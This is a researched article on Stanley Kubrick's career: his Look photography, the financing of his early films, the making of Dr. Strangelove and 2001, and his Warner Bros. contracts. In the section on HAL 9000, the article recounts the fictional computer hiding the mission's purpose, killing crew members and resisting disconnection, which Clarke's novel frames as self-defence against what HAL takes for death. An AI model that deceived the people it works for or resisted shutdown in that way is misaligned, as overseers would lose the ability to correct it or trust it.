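# Stanley Kubrick's Career: From Look Photographer to 2001 and the Unmade A.I. Film

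## From Look magazine to Hollywood and England, 1945–1962

Stanley Kubrick (1928–1999) was an American director, producer and writer who made thirteen feature films, among them the nuclear-war comedy *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the space film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and the horror film *The Shining* (1980). Critics regularly place *2001* among the greatest films ever made. He was a magazine photographer before he became a director, and for his first five years in film he funded most of his work with savings, family money, loans and, for a while, unemployment cheques.

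### Five years at *Look*

President Franklin D. Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. The next day Kubrick, a high-school student in the Bronx, photographed a glum newspaper vendor among the headlines and took the picture to Manhattan to sell. Panzer (2005) reports in *Vanity Fair* that the *Daily News* offered him $10. *Look*, a mass-market picture magazine and *Life*'s main rival, offered $25 and printed the photograph on 26 June 1945. The Museum of the City of New York, which holds many of his negatives, gives his age at this first sale as 17, but he was born on 26 July 1928 and was still 16 when the photograph was published.

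*Look* hired him as an apprentice in 1946, at $50 a week. According to the museum's press release for its exhibition *Through a Different Lens* (2018), his name first appeared among the staff photographers in the issue of 7 January 1947. His first long assignment, on subway passengers, followed two months later.

At *Life*, Panzer explains, pictures passed from photographer to picture editor to art department, and a managing editor made the final choice. At *Look*, a writer, whose title was "producer", decided how to tell a story together with a photographer, a researcher and an art director. They wanted a sequence with a picture to catch the reader, a run of episodes and a strong last image. Some photographers found this tedious. Arthur Leipzig, who worked for a New York newspaper at the time, complained that the editors "always wanted you to follow someone around". Kubrick took to it, and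 the magazine let him act as producer of his own stories as well as photographer. He also shot far more than *Look* could print. Ross (2011), in *The Tale of the Shoe Shine Boy*, counts 202 images for a single 1947 assignment about a twelve-year-old from Brooklyn, most of them never published.

"Prizefighter", which *Look* published on 18 January 1949, was the assignment that mattered most for Kubrick's films. It follows Walter Cartier, a middleweight boxer living in Greenwich Village, through a day. After an establishing shot, the story moves to the bedroom Cartier shared with his twin brother Vincent, then to breakfast, to church and towards the ring. The text covered what photographs could not show, such as his manager's business worries and Cartier's plan to leave boxing for law school if the big purses did not come within a year. Kubrick had far more than one day's material. The Museum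 of the City of New York's *Prizefighters* (2012) shows Cartier in a restaurant, on a beach with a girlfriend and at a punching bag, and Panzer mentions two different fights, one lost to Tony D'Amico and one won in the first round against Jimmy Mangia. Jon Dieringer, who compared the contact sheets with the later film in TIME's *From Photography to Film*, concluded that Kubrick had built the story mainly from scenes he staged. Kubrick often used infrared film under hard overhead light, which threw heavy shadows across Cartier's face.

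Estimates of how much Kubrick shot for *Look* vary. Donald Albrecht, co-curator of the museum's exhibition, puts its holdings at 129 assignments and more than 12,000 negatives. Hoffman (2018), in *See a different kind of Stanley Kubrick film*, reports that the curators went through about 15,000 images. The catalogue biography in the University of the Arts London's *Stanley Kubrick Archive*, the collection of his working papers, credits him with over 300 jobs, and Bird in Flight's *Expertise*, a weaker source, gives a total of 27,000 photographs. Winks (2018), in *Processing and Cataloging the LOOK Magazine Collection*, notes that the museum has only the stories about New York City, while most of the magazine's archive is in the Library of Congress. This explains some of the gap, since Kubrick also worked in Portugal, Florida and Chicago. The museum's count of 129 assignments is therefore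 best read as a minimum.

### Films on private money

Kubrick's school friend Alexander Singer worked at *The March of Time*, a monthly newsreel series for cinemas, and through him Kubrick learned that a proper short film could cost $40,000. He thought he could make one for much less and sell it to Singer's employer. According to Peter Krämer's *Stanley Kubrick and the Internationalisation of Postwar Hollywood*, in 1950 he used his savings and some money from his father to turn the Cartier story into a sixteen-minute documentary, *Day of the Fight*. The film did cost much less, but *The March of Time* did not buy it.

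Kubrick used the Look photographs as a storyboard, the set of pictures from which a director plans shots. They already showed many of the camera angles and much of the lighting he would use in the scenes before the bout. He could not plan the bout itself. He and Singer filmed it live with Eyemos, sturdy newsreel cameras that held 100 feet of film, enough for one minute. Each round lasted three minutes, so one of them shot while the other reloaded. A third operator filmed from high in the auditorium. Cartier won by a knockout while Singer's camera was running. Kubrick later said that his only training on a film camera had been a demonstration at an equipment-hire house.

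Panzer says the shooting cost $300 and the soundtrack, with a newsreader's narration and an original score, another $3,500. The usual figure for the total is $3,900. RKO-Pathé bought the film for $4,000, which left Kubrick a profit of about $100, and released it in spring 1951. Hoffman says Kubrick resigned from *Look* in August 1950, but Panzer says he resigned the day after he saw the film at the Paramount Theater. The earlier date fits better with Krämer's chronology, in which RKO bought the film in the summer of 1950 and agreed to pay for another.

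Kubrick's second short, *Flying Padre* (1951), was a nine-minute film about a priest in New Mexico who flew to his scattered congregation. His third, *The Seafarers* (1953), was a half-hour promotional film for a sailors' union and his first work in colour. Both were commissions, so someone else took the financial risk. Krämer also lists a 1952 film about the World Assembly of Youth, made for the US State Department. However, James Fenwick found little evidence that Kubrick was involved, according to Hunt's (2021) review of Fenwick's book *Stanley Kubrick Produces*.

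By then he was well into making his first feature, *Fear and Desire* (1953), which follows four soldiers behind enemy lines in an unnamed war. Another school friend, Howard Sackler, wrote the script, and Kubrick directed, photographed and edited the film. Accounts differ on who paid for it. According to the University of the Arts London, $10,000 came from his father and $3,000 from his uncle Martin Perveler, who owned drugstores in Los Angeles. Krämer says Perveler was the main backer, as does Paul Mazursky, one of the actors, in Film Comment's *Kubrick’s First Feature*. Jeff Stafford, writing for the American film channel TCM, recounts that Perveler first asked for a percentage of every film his nephew would ever make. Kubrick refused, and they settled on a contract for one film.

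The crew lived in a deserted Boy Scout camp in the San Gabriel Mountains in California. They had no dolly, the wheeled platform for moving shots, so Kubrick mounted the camera on a baby carriage. They could not afford a fog machine, so he filled an insecticide sprayer with mineral oil and water, which made good fog but choked everyone present. The ruinous expense was the sound. Mazursky remembers a wire recorder that ran alongside the camera and produced a track so bad that it could serve only as a guide, though many accounts say Kubrick shot the film silent to save money. About a year later the actors had to re-record every line in a New York studio, in time with the picture. Mazursky guessed that this alone cost $20,000. Music for 23 players and the editing added more, and Metrograph's *Fear and Desire* reports that the film, budgeted at about $10,000, ended up costing about $53,000. A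 research page on the film, also titled *Fear and Desire*, argues that Kubrick overspent because he did not yet know how to re-record sound, not because re-recording was itself a mistake.

The producer Richard de Rochemont, who had earlier declined to back the film, helped Kubrick finish it in return for work on a television series about Abraham Lincoln. The University of Manchester's *Venice Film Festival Reconstructs How Stanley Kubrick’s First Film ‘Fear and Desire’* reports Fenwick's discovery that the film was first shown in Venice on 18 August 1952, under the title *Shape of Fear*, in a section for scientific films and art documentaries. The major studios turned it down, but Joseph Burstyn, a distributor of European art films, released it in April 1953 to kind reviews and small audiences. Kubrick later tried to keep it out of circulation, calling it "a completely inept oddity, boring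 and pretentious".

For *Killer's Kiss* (1955), Kubrick chose a subject that was easier to sell, a crime story about a boxer, a dance-hall hostess and her violent boss. He formed a company, Minotaur Productions. According to the University of the Arts London, Perveler arranged a syndicate that raised $50,000 of the $75,000 cost. *Kubrick and Production* (Fenwick, 2021), which draws on contracts and letters, reports that the rest came from promissory notes, loans and deferred bills with a film laboratory, a sound company and an equipment firm. In exchange, Kubrick signed away the profits. His creditors wanted only to be repaid, so he kept creative control. He stopped shooting every Friday afternoon to collect his unemployment cheque.

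Kubrick had trouble with sound again on *Killer's Kiss*. He began by recording on location but gave up because the microphone booms cast shadows and restricted the camera. After twelve to fourteen weeks of shooting, he spent about seven months and $35,000 on the soundtrack, close to half the cost of the film. It was still a better investment than his first feature. United Artists, a distributor looking for new independent producers, bought the film and offered to put money into his next picture.

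### Harris-Kubrick Pictures

Singer had meanwhile introduced Kubrick to James B. Harris, a wealthy young man who wanted to get into films. Harris told Feeney (2013), in *In the Trenches with Stanley Kubrick*, that he was impressed that *Killer's Kiss* existed at all, because he was always hearing of people who ran out of money while making a film. In 1955 the two formed Harris-Kubrick Pictures.

A producer finds the story, raises the money, hires people and is responsible for the budget. Kubrick had been doing all of that as well as directing, operating the camera and editing. Harris now took over the deals, working mainly with literary properties. A producer can buy the film rights to a book outright or take an option, a payment that reserves those rights for a set time while he looks for backers. A treatment, which is a prose account of the film's story, may come next, followed by the screenplay.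 Pre-production covers everything before shooting, including the script, research, design, casting and technical tests. Most projects are abandoned before shooting begins. Krämer counts four further crime stories that the partners worked on between 1955 and 1958, and three war projects after that, none of which they shot. *The German Lieutenant*, about paratroopers at the end of the Second World War, had a finished script and an American star in mind, and letters had gone out to studios in Germany and England, when Kubrick dropped it for a better offer.

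The partners' first film was *The Killing* (1956), about a racetrack robbery. Harris bought the source novel, Lionel White's *Clean Break*, for $10,000. He paid a third of the production cost and United Artists paid the rest. The budget was less than a third of the Hollywood average, but *Killer's Kiss* had cost less than a tenth of that average and *Fear and Desire* about a twentieth. Kubrick had a professional cast and crew for the first time. Union rules barred him from being both director and cinematographer, so the production hired Lucien Ballard, an established cameraman. Harris recalled that on the first day Ballard laid the camera track and chose a lens to suit himself, saying nobody would notice. Kubrick quietly told him to do as directed or leave, and Ballard rebuilt the track.

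They finished in 24 days. The novel tells the robbery out of order, from several people's points of view, and the film keeps that structure. People walked out of the preview, and friends advised a conventional version. Kubrick and Harris rented an editing room and put the scenes in chronological order, but after watching half of the result they disliked it and changed everything back. The film opened as the lower half of a double bill and earned little, but its reviews brought an offer from Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer (MGM) to develop a film from the studio's stock of stories. Kubrick spent months on a Stefan Zweig novella before the project collapsed.

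*Paths of Glory* (1957), based on a novel by Humphrey Cobb, is about three French soldiers in the First World War whom the army executes as an example after a hopeless attack fails. No one would finance the film without a star. Kirk Douglas agreed to play the colonel who defends the soldiers, and United Artists then put up $935,000. Douglas's company, Bryna Productions, has a credit on the film, but according to the University of the Arts London, the company neither financed nor produced it.

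In return, Douglas got a contract, dated January 1957, that required Harris and Kubrick to make four pictures for Bryna. Fenwick found it in Douglas's papers. Two of the pictures had to star Douglas, he could choose the stories, and if either partner defaulted, their company would forfeit the books it owned. Kubrick refused to sign a revised version. The partners worked with other companies in breach of the terms and discussed dissolving their own. A termination agreement in 1958 imposed fees on their future films and barred them from casting certain stars, and the final release, in 1961, cost them another $40,000. Fenwick thinks this began Kubrick's habit of refusing to cooperate in order to win control, and the later correspondence he quotes supports this.

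The shoot in Munich took 66 days. For the attack across no-man's-land, Kubrick lined up six cameras along the edge of the field and assigned each of the hundreds of extras a numbered zone to die in. He did not have the same control over the advertising. He wanted it to reach young city audiences and show the one significant female character, but United Artists advertised the film as an action picture. Critics admired the film, and the *Saturday Review* named it the best of 1957. Some accounts call it his first commercial success, while Krämer says that none of his films before *Spartacus* was one.

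### *Spartacus*, *Lolita* and the move to England

Kubrick spent most of 1958 working on a Western for Marlon Brando, who then decided to direct it himself. In February 1959 Douglas, the star and executive producer of *Spartacus* (1960), an epic about a Roman slave revolt, fired its director, Anthony Mann, and asked Kubrick to take over. Harris agreed to lend him out, and Kubrick reportedly received $150,000. He inherited a script by Dalton Trumbo, a cast that included Laurence Olivier and one of the largest budgets in American film history. He shot nearly everything after the opening sequence, spent months in Spain on the battles and took part in script revisions and editing. But Douglas was in charge, and Kubrick had little say over the script, about which the two men quarrelled. *Spartacus* sold more tickets in America than any other film released in 1960 and won four Academy Awards. It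 gave Kubrick bargaining power that his own films had not, but it also left him with a lasting dislike of working under someone else's control.

He and Harris had already bought the film rights to *Lolita*, Vladimir Nabokov's novel about a professor's obsession with a twelve-year-old girl, for $125,000, according to Criterion, the home-video publisher. Nabokov delivered a 400-page script, which Kubrick estimated would run for seven hours. The partners rewrote it, keeping about a fifth, but left Nabokov the sole screenwriting credit, according to TCM's *The Big Idea*. Criterion says United Artists, Warner Bros. and Columbia refused the film; in another account, the obstacle at Warner Bros. was clauses that would have given the studio complete control. Eliot Hyman, whose company Seven Arts financed the film, offered a $1 million deal with a clause that left artistic decisions to Kubrick and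 Harris. MGM agreed to distribute it.

Kubrick shot *Lolita* in England over 88 days between October 1960 and March 1961. One reason was the Eady levy, a British subsidy that a production could claim if 80 per cent of its crew were British. According to the University of the Arts London, another was that MGM had money it was obliged to spend on a film in Britain. SlashFilm's *Stanley Kubrick Was Forced To Leave America To Find Funding For Lolita* adds, at second hand, that the backers insisted on England to keep costs down. These explanations are compatible, and none was unusual. Krämer shows that Hollywood companies were moving productions to Europe throughout the 1950s for cheaper labour, for subsidies and to be near audiences that were growing while those in America shrank.

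Kubrick did not have complete creative control over *Lolita*, though TCM calls it the first film on which he did. Fenwick, in *Lolita Censorship and Controversy*, found that Hyman was in constant touch with Kubrick and Harris to make sure they followed the recommendations of the American and British censors, without whose approval Seven Arts might never have recovered its money. Kubrick agreed to leave out love scenes and any clear statement of the girl's age. He did not control publicity either. When he and Harris picked their own publicist, Seven Arts used the contract to make them drop him, and in August 1961 Kubrick wrote to Hyman that producers understood publicity better than studios did. Still, no one took the script or the editing away from him. The film, released in 1962, made both partners financially independent, and they parted amicably that year over the tone of what became *Dr.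 Strangelove*.

The dates given for Kubrick's move to England vary because he began working there and living there at different times. Some accounts say he settled in 1961, and the University of the Arts London says only "the early 1960s". Krämer puts the permanent move later, during the making of *2001*, and treats *Lolita* and *Dr. Strangelove* as two productions that happened to shoot in Britain under a single deal with Seven Arts. Krämer's dating seems the most careful, because Kubrick was in New York in April 1964, after both films were finished, and met the novelist Arthur C. Clarke there to discuss a film about space.

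## Dr. Strangelove and 2001: A Space Odyssey, 1962–1968

Before he turned to space, Kubrick spent more than two years on nuclear war. Brain Pickings' *November 27, 1965* (2013) quotes Jeremy Bernstein, a physicist who profiled Kubrick for the *New Yorker* in 1966, tracing this interest to the building of the Berlin Wall in 1961. Kubrick started with the specialist literature. All The Right Movies' *50 interesting and bomb dropping facts about Dr. Strangelove*, a weak source, reports that he read around 50 books and consulted the Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank. Its head, Alastair Buchan, recommended the thriller *Red Alert*.

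### *Red Alert* becomes *Dr. Strangelove*

Peter George, a former Royal Air Force officer, published *Red Alert* in 1958. In the novel, General Quinten, the ill but sane commander of an American bomber base, reasons that Soviet intercontinental missiles will soon be ready and that the side that has them first can win a war, so he sends his bombers to attack at once. Major Howard, who serves on the base, works out the recall code from Quinten's notebook. One plane flies on, but it crashes and its bomb explodes away from any city. The Soviet leader demands an American city in exchange, and the two governments narrowly draw back.

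The economist Thomas Schelling, who worked on nuclear deterrence and later won a Nobel Prize, reviewed the novel, and the *Observer* reprinted the review in London. Kubrick saw it there and asked George to write a screenplay, according to an interview with Schelling quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Schelling and Kubrick* (2005). Buchan may also have recommended the book. Kubrick and George then spent an afternoon and evening with Schelling and two other nuclear strategists, Morton Halperin and William Kaufmann, working on how the war could start. George had written the novel before missiles became the main nuclear weapon. Headquarters can call back a bomber during the hours it takes to reach its target, but not a missile, which arrives in about half an hour. "We had a hell of a time getting that damn war started," Schelling recalled. They decided it would take somebody crazy in the Air Force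 to start it.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Dr. Strangelove Or* (2018) calls Schelling the film's technical adviser, which overstates his role in one long conversation. Many accounts also name Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, but Schelling did not list him among those present at that conversation. The Federation of American Scientists describes the title character, a German-born presidential adviser, as a mixture of Kahn, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun and the physicist Edward Teller. This makes Kahn a target of the film's satire but does not show that he advised on it. The clearest link to Kahn is his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which discusses a "Doomsday Machine", a device that would automatically destroy all human life if an enemy crossed a set line. Kahn thought the device would frighten an enemy very well but rejected it because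 nobody could control it.

In Dr. Strangelove, General Jack D. Ripper believes that fluoridated water is a communist plot and orders his bombers to attack the Soviet Union under Plan R. The plan lets a lower commander order nuclear retaliation without the president's approval if a Soviet attack has killed the leadership in Washington. The crews then switch their radios to a device that blocks every message without the right three-letter prefix, so that the enemy cannot send a false recall. Only Ripper knows the prefix, and he shoots himself. The Pentagon starts transmitting all of the roughly 17,000 combinations, which would take two and a half days. A British officer on the base guesses the letters from Ripper's doodles, and the surviving bombers turn back, except for one whose radio a Soviet missile has wrecked. That bomber has also lost fuel and changed its target, so the Soviet defences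 look for it in the wrong place.

By then the Soviet ambassador has told the Americans about the Doomsday Machine. Its computers will set off buried bombs if they detect a nuclear attack or an attempt to disarm the machine, and the fallout will cover the Earth for 93 years. Dr. Strangelove explains that the designers took the decision away from human beings because an enemy might doubt that a person would carry out such a threat. The threat deters only an enemy who has heard of it, but the Soviet premier was waiting until the following Monday to announce it. The last bomber drops its bomb, which sets off the machine.

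*Red Alert* also has a Soviet "super bomb", but the Soviet leader has to decide whether to use it. Krämer, the historian of Kubrick's early productions, reads the film as a correction of the novel, because automatic retaliation keeps the peace at the end of George's story but destroys the world in Kubrick's. In *The Reader on Red Alert*, Allen (2017) argues that the novel's ending is much less confident than Krämer suggests, since chance nearly caused the disaster and could do so again. He also argues that George himself took part in changing the story for the film.

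The dated scripts that Allen compares support him on the second point. They also show that the comedy was added in stages, though Schelling remembered Kubrick and George choosing a "nightmare comedy" after their session with him. The script of 31 August 1962 already has an ambassador called de Sade and a colonel called "Bat" Guano, but the president still makes an earnest speech warning that the bomb cannot deter "a madman, or a short-circuit, or an error in judgment". By January 1963 Ripper has his theories about fluoride. Kubrick filmed a version of the president's speech that March and cut it in editing. Allen argues that no character in a film full of caricatures could credibly deliver the message.

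After the split with Harris, who preferred a serious thriller, Kubrick produced *Dr. Strangelove* alone, for Columbia Pictures. Harris's first film as a director, *The Bedford Incident* (1965), is a straight drama about a nuclear confrontation at sea.

Terry Southern, an American satirical novelist, joined in November 1962 and reworked the script in the weeks before shooting. In 1964, publicity for another film presented him as the writer of *Dr. Strangelove*, and Kubrick and George objected publicly. The screen credit names all three men. Mick Broderick, quoted by Allen, examined the writers' papers and concluded that commentators have overestimated Southern's share at the expense of George and, to a lesser degree, Harris. The August script partly supports this conclusion, because it contained the comic names before Southern arrived, though the fluoride theories could be Southern's.

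Columbia released the film in January 1964. It cost $1.8 million and took in $9.7 million, according to the reference page *Dr. Strangelove*. The film received four Academy Award nominations, including best picture, and won a Hugo, the main award in science fiction.

### Writing *2001* with Arthur C. Clarke

The Hugo for *Dr. Strangelove* is less surprising given that a 1962 script for the film had an alien narrator looking back on a long-dead Earth. *What was HAL?* (Abrams, 2017), a study based on the Stanley Kubrick Archive, describes this script. Kubrick dropped the narrator but stayed interested in aliens. In late March 1964 he wrote to Arthur C. Clarke, a British science-fiction writer living in Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), about making "the proverbial 'really good' science-fiction movie". He wanted it to include the reasons for believing in intelligent life elsewhere, the effect its discovery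 would have on Earth, and a landing on the Moon and Mars. The letter appears in BFI's *The letter from Stanley Kubrick that started 2001*. Clarke replied on 8 April, and they met in New York on 22 April.

Kubrick's first choice was Clarke's novel *Childhood's End*, but another director held an option on it. Clarke offered six short stories instead, and in May Kubrick chose "The Sentinel" (1951). In this story of a few pages, an explorer on the Moon finds a small pyramid that aliens left there long ago and realises it is an alarm. By reaching it, humans have shown that they can leave their planet. The story supplied one episode of the film, the discovery of the monolith, a black slab buried on the Moon. Clarke drew on another of his stories, "Encounter in the Dawn", for the opening, in which a monolith leads humanity's ape-like ancestors to use bones as weapons. Kubrick and Clarke still had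 to invent the voyage to Jupiter, the computer and the ending.

Clarke and Kubrick planned to write a novel first, free of the limits of film, and then adapt it into a screenplay, but they wrote a 130-page treatment and then worked on the novel and the screenplay at the same time. Clarke used early footage when he revised the book. In February 1965 they submitted the treatment, then called *Journey Beyond the Stars*, to MGM, which agreed to finance the film for a reported $5 million. A draft contract that May named Alfred Hitchcock, Billy Wilder and David Lean as possible replacements if Kubrick became unavailable. By early 1966, according to Abrams, Kubrick was writing most of the script himself, and he kept revising it throughout shooting and for more than a year afterwards.

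### Research, shooting and effects

This time, Kubrick's specialists worked for him for months or years. Frederick Ordway, a writer on spaceflight, and Harry Lange, a designer, both came from NASA. In the summer of 1965 Kubrick also hired Graphic Films, a California company that made technical films for NASA and the Air Force, to draw storyboards for up to 30 minutes of the film. The Museum of the Moving Image's *Graphic Films and the Inception of 2001* describes the letters that Con Pederson of Graphic Films sent to England that August. Pederson had asked several scientists what could realistically power a ship to Jupiter. He conceded that nobody had to build a working ship, but he wanted the film to respect the elementary facts.

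Pederson also sent a test reel by the experimental film-maker John Whitney, who called his technique slit-scanning. The camera photographs artwork through a narrow slit while the camera or the artwork moves and the shutter stays open, so that a still picture smears into a streak of light. Douglas Trumbull, a background artist who left Graphic Films to work for Kubrick, adapted it for the corridor of coloured light that the surviving astronaut travels through near the end. For the living quarters of the spaceship *Discovery*, the production built a rotating wheel that Science Friday's *50 years ago the odyssey to craft 2001* describes as 38 feet across and 30 tons. As it turned, an actor walking at the bottom stayed in place, and a camera fixed to the set made him appear to walk round the inside.

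Bernstein, in a profile quoted by Afflictor, counted 35 artists and designers and more than 25 effects people working on 2001. They had to decide details that NASA could put off, such as what hats stewardesses would wear on a spaceship. The hats were padded in case the stewardesses floated into the ceiling. Shooting began in December 1965 and took seven months, and the effects took almost two more years. The film ended up costing $10.5 million, about twice what MGM had first agreed to.

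Much of the research was never explained on screen. Kubrick had filmed interviews with 21 scientists and other thinkers for a ten-minute prologue, to show audiences that life beyond Earth was a respectable subject. In a statement reproduced by Scraps from the Loft, he said he dropped it after the first screening for MGM executives. He also removed the narration, much of the dialogue and an original score by Alex North, which he replaced with existing music by Richard Strauss, Johann Strauss, György Ligeti and Aram Khachaturian. Poole (2018) notes in *The Myth of Progress* that Kubrick's advisers had considered the narration essential. Kubrick had not told his technical staff that he wanted a future so plausible that viewers would take it for granted.

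### HAL and its advisers

The computer that runs *Discovery* was originally called Athena, the name used in the full screenplay of July 1965 and in a design description dated 20 July 1965 by Eliot Noyes, an industrial designer who worked for IBM. According to Computer History Museum's *Description of "Athena" (later HAL 9000) computer design* (1965), the document refers to the production as the "IBM Movie". In the notes, which Smithsonian's *2001* quotes, Athena keeps the ship's log, takes spoken orders, answers in a synthetic female voice and does nothing sinister. A drawing from the same day, Computer History Museum's *Design drawing of "Athena" (later HAL 9000) computer* (1965), shows a command post inside the machine.

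Pederson gave different advice, telling Kubrick that within a decade or so computers would shrink to "little featureless magic boxes", according to Museum of the Moving Image's *The Design of HAL 9000*. Kubrick found IBM's proposal too complex. Ordway reported that Kubrick wanted a computer room with equipment that actors could use in action scenes. The film uses parts of both ideas. The astronauts talk to a red lens on a small panel, and the computer's memory fills a room that a man can float into.

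IBM also supplied equipment and helped with the flat electronic "newspad" the astronauts watch the news on. On 22 September 1965, in a memo printed in BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks ‘mad computer expert’*, Kubrick asked Roger Caras, the vice-president of his production company, whether IBM could lend him "a mad computer expert" to advise on dialogue and jargon. Almost a year later, with shooting over, he wrote again to ask whether IBM knew that one of the main themes was "a psychotic computer", because he did not want the company to feel swindled. Caras replied that he had told IBM's head of public relations that HAL causes deaths, and that IBM had no objection as long as its name was not linked to the failure. Abrams adds that IBM still had its logos removed from *Discovery*'s instrument panels and advised its employees not to see the film.

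Each letter of HAL comes one place before the matching letter of IBM in the alphabet. Kubrick and Clarke denied that this was intentional and said the name stood for "heuristically programmed algorithmic computer". Abrams suspects a joke, though he accepts that nobody will ever know for certain. He cites a calculation that puts the odds against coincidence at 8,788 to 1, but the calculation assumes three letters drawn at random, and the writers presumably wanted a name that could pass for a man's. Kubrick worried about embarrassing IBM, which slightly supports the denial.

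In *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, one of a series of Web of Stories interviews filmed in 2011, Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a founder of artificial intelligence research, recalled that Kubrick first came to ask about computer graphics. After seeing what several laboratories could do, Kubrick decided that animators did it better. Artists drew the flickering displays on HAL's screens by hand. Kubrick later invited Minsky to the studio and asked whether computers would speak coherently by the year 2001. Minsky said that their voices would be good but that he doubted they would understand much of what they said. Bernstein's profile is more optimistic, reporting that Kubrick was pleased to learn that what he planned for his computers was likely to be possible by then. Bernstein wrote at the time from Kubrick's side, while Minsky was speaking 45 years later and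 knew how things had turned out.

Minsky did not design HAL's breakdown. In *Stanley Kubrick scraps the tetrahedron*, he explained that Kubrick would not tell him the plot. The alien object was then a black tetrahedron, and Minsky saw Kubrick abandon it after a visitor failed to recognise the shape. According to *I created part of "2001"* (2011), Minsky's most concrete contribution was a sketch, on the back of an envelope, of the mechanical hands on the ship's small repair craft.

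The evidence on I. J. Good is thinner. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codes. In the mid-1960s he published a paper on the "ultraintelligent machine", which would surpass people at every intellectual task and so could design better machines than itself. According to Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009), he advised Kubrick in Hollywood in 1967, and the obituary *Professor Jack Good* lists this among his first assignments in America. But a photograph taken during production shows Good with Ordway at the studio in Borehamwood, north of London, and another page from Virginia Tech says he did the work before he moved to the United States in 1967. England is much more likely. Good also sat for one of the prologue interviews and suggested that computers might have personality traits, according to an article in the *Independent* quoted on Slashdot (2005).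 His influence is easiest to see in Clarke's novel, in which "Minsky and Good" discover in the 1980s how to grow artificial neural networks.

HAL's character came mainly from Kubrick. In a February 1966 script known as "The Other Hal Screenplay", he described the computer as "a conscious being, capable of pain and pleasure". Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick* reproduces a draft scene in which a second HAL tells Bowman, the surviving astronaut, to go ahead and disconnect the first because it has become dangerously unreliable. Kubrick cut this second HAL, leaving only an identical computer on Earth that never speaks. During shooting, Kubrick sometimes read HAL's lines to the actors in a Bronx accent. The Canadian actor Douglas Rain recorded HAL's calm voice for the finished film.

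In the film, HAL begins to fail shortly after telling Bowman that there are "extremely odd things about this mission". It predicts that a part of the ship's antenna will fail, but Bowman fetches the part and finds nothing wrong with it, and Mission Control reports that the computer on Earth disagrees with HAL. HAL blames human error. Bowman and his colleague Poole shut themselves in a repair craft to discuss disconnecting HAL, which reads their lips through the window. It kills Poole while he is outside the ship, turns off the life support of three hibernating crew members and refuses to let Bowman back in, telling him that the plan to disconnect it would endanger the mission. Bowman forces his way in through an airlock and removes HAL's memory piece by piece. HAL pleads with him and finally sings "Daisy Bell", which an IBM 704 had sung in 1961, according to The Register's *2001* (2018).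 A recorded message then reveals that the mission is following a signal that the monolith sent to Jupiter, and that HAL knew this but Bowman and Poole did not.

Clarke's novel says that the secret contributed to HAL's breakdown, a connection the film leaves viewers to guess. In the novel, HAL's makers built it to handle information without distortion or concealment, and the mission's planners then ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two men it worked with every day. The conflict led to small mistakes, which led to the threat of disconnection. HAL had never slept and took disconnection for death, so it defended itself and meant to complete the mission alone. On this account HAL resembles the Doomsday Machine, since the fault lies in what people instructed it to do. The film also permits a simpler reading, in which HAL makes an error about the antenna and kills to cover it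 up.

### Release and reputation

*2001* opened in Washington on 2 April 1968, and within days Kubrick had cut nineteen minutes from it. Renata Adler, in the *New York Times*, found the film "somewhere between hypnotic and immensely boring". The novelist Ray Bradbury and the Russian director Andrei Tarkovsky thought it too slow, according to *Impossible Spectacle of 2001* (Asimov's Science Fiction, 2025). Some of the harshest judgments came from science-fiction writers who had expected an explanation of the technology. Frederik Pohl called the film a wasted opportunity, and Lester del Rey did not consider it proper science fiction. Several hostile critics later changed their minds.

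In a *Playboy* interview that P.U.L.S.E reprints, Kubrick cited the record attendance for *2001* as a sign of good word of mouth. Poole reports that the film was still running in many cities when Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969. According to Abrams, it took $3 million in its first eleven weeks, when only selected cinemas with large curved screens were showing it, and another $6 million in general release. Reference works give a worldwide total of $148.5 million, which covers all its releases over the decades.

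Kubrick won the Academy Award for visual effects for *2001*, the only Oscar of his career. He had taken the credit for designing and directing the effects, and the award named him alone, although Trumbull, Pederson and others had supervised the work. In the most recent poll of the greatest films by the British magazine *Sight & Sound*, in 2022, critics ranked *2001* sixth and directors ranked it first.

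## The later films and how Kubrick worked, 1968–1999

After *2001*, Kubrick wanted to film the life of Napoleon. He spent about two years on research and read several hundred books. His researcher Andrew Birkin went to Elba, Austerlitz and Waterloo and took thousands of photographs. For the battles, Kubrick hoped to hire a country's army, with up to 40,000 infantry and 10,000 cavalry. MGM cancelled the film in 1969, when it was nearly ready to shoot. Accounts blame the projected cost, a change of ownership at the studio and the poor reception of *Waterloo*, a Soviet co-production about Napoleon's last campaign. That film opened in 1970, too late to have prompted MGM's decision, though it may have put off other backers.

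### The arrangement with Warner Bros.

Kubrick made his last five films for Warner Bros. In 1970 he signed a contract for three pictures, and in 1984 or 1985 he signed another for three more, of which he finished two. According to a company memo that Fenwick cites, the first contract gave him control over all the key creative and business decisions. Ted Ashley, who ran the company, and John Calley, its head of production, believed films turned out better when the studio left producers alone. Clint Eastwood and John Boorman had similar freedom there.

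The studio had the most say over the budget. Kubrick had to pitch each idea with a suitable budget, and in 1972 Calley agreed to put $2.5 million into *Barry Lyndon* on condition that Kubrick approach major stars. Kubrick kept his costs within the normal range by using small crews and rehiring the same people. Fenwick infers that the contracts set no time limit, and in April 1975 Kubrick wrote to Calley asking the studio to "bear" with his slow methods. Lightman (1976) noted in *Photographing Stanley Kubrick's Barry Lyndon* that Kubrick also had final cut, the right to decide which version of a film the studio releases.

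Kubrick now spent much of his time on publicity and distribution, which United Artists and Seven Arts had kept from him. He supervised advertising, dubbing and the artwork for video releases. In 1975 he asked for an analysis of the main American cinemas to judge the studio's distribution plan for *Barry Lyndon*, and he covered the plan with queries. The following year Julian Senior of Warner Bros. advised colleagues in South America that "it really is simpler to give Mr. Kubrick what he wants".

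*Eyes Wide Shut*, Kubrick's last film, may have been the first he proposed to the studio. Far Out's *How 'Eyes Wide Shut' became a full-circle moment for Stanley Kubrick* quotes a recollection that the 1970 contract was for *Traumnovelle*, Arthur Schnitzler's novella about a married couple's sexual fantasies, and that Kubrick postponed it because he disliked his script. The order of events is uncertain because, in other accounts, he had settled on *A Clockwork Orange* by the end of 1969.

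### Candlelight and the Steadicam

*Barry Lyndon* (1975), from Thackeray's novel, follows an Irish adventurer who marries into the eighteenth-century English aristocracy. Kubrick wanted to film its night interiors by candlelight alone. His cameraman, John Alcott, told Lightman that they had discussed doing this for *Napoleon*, but that no lens at the time was fast enough.

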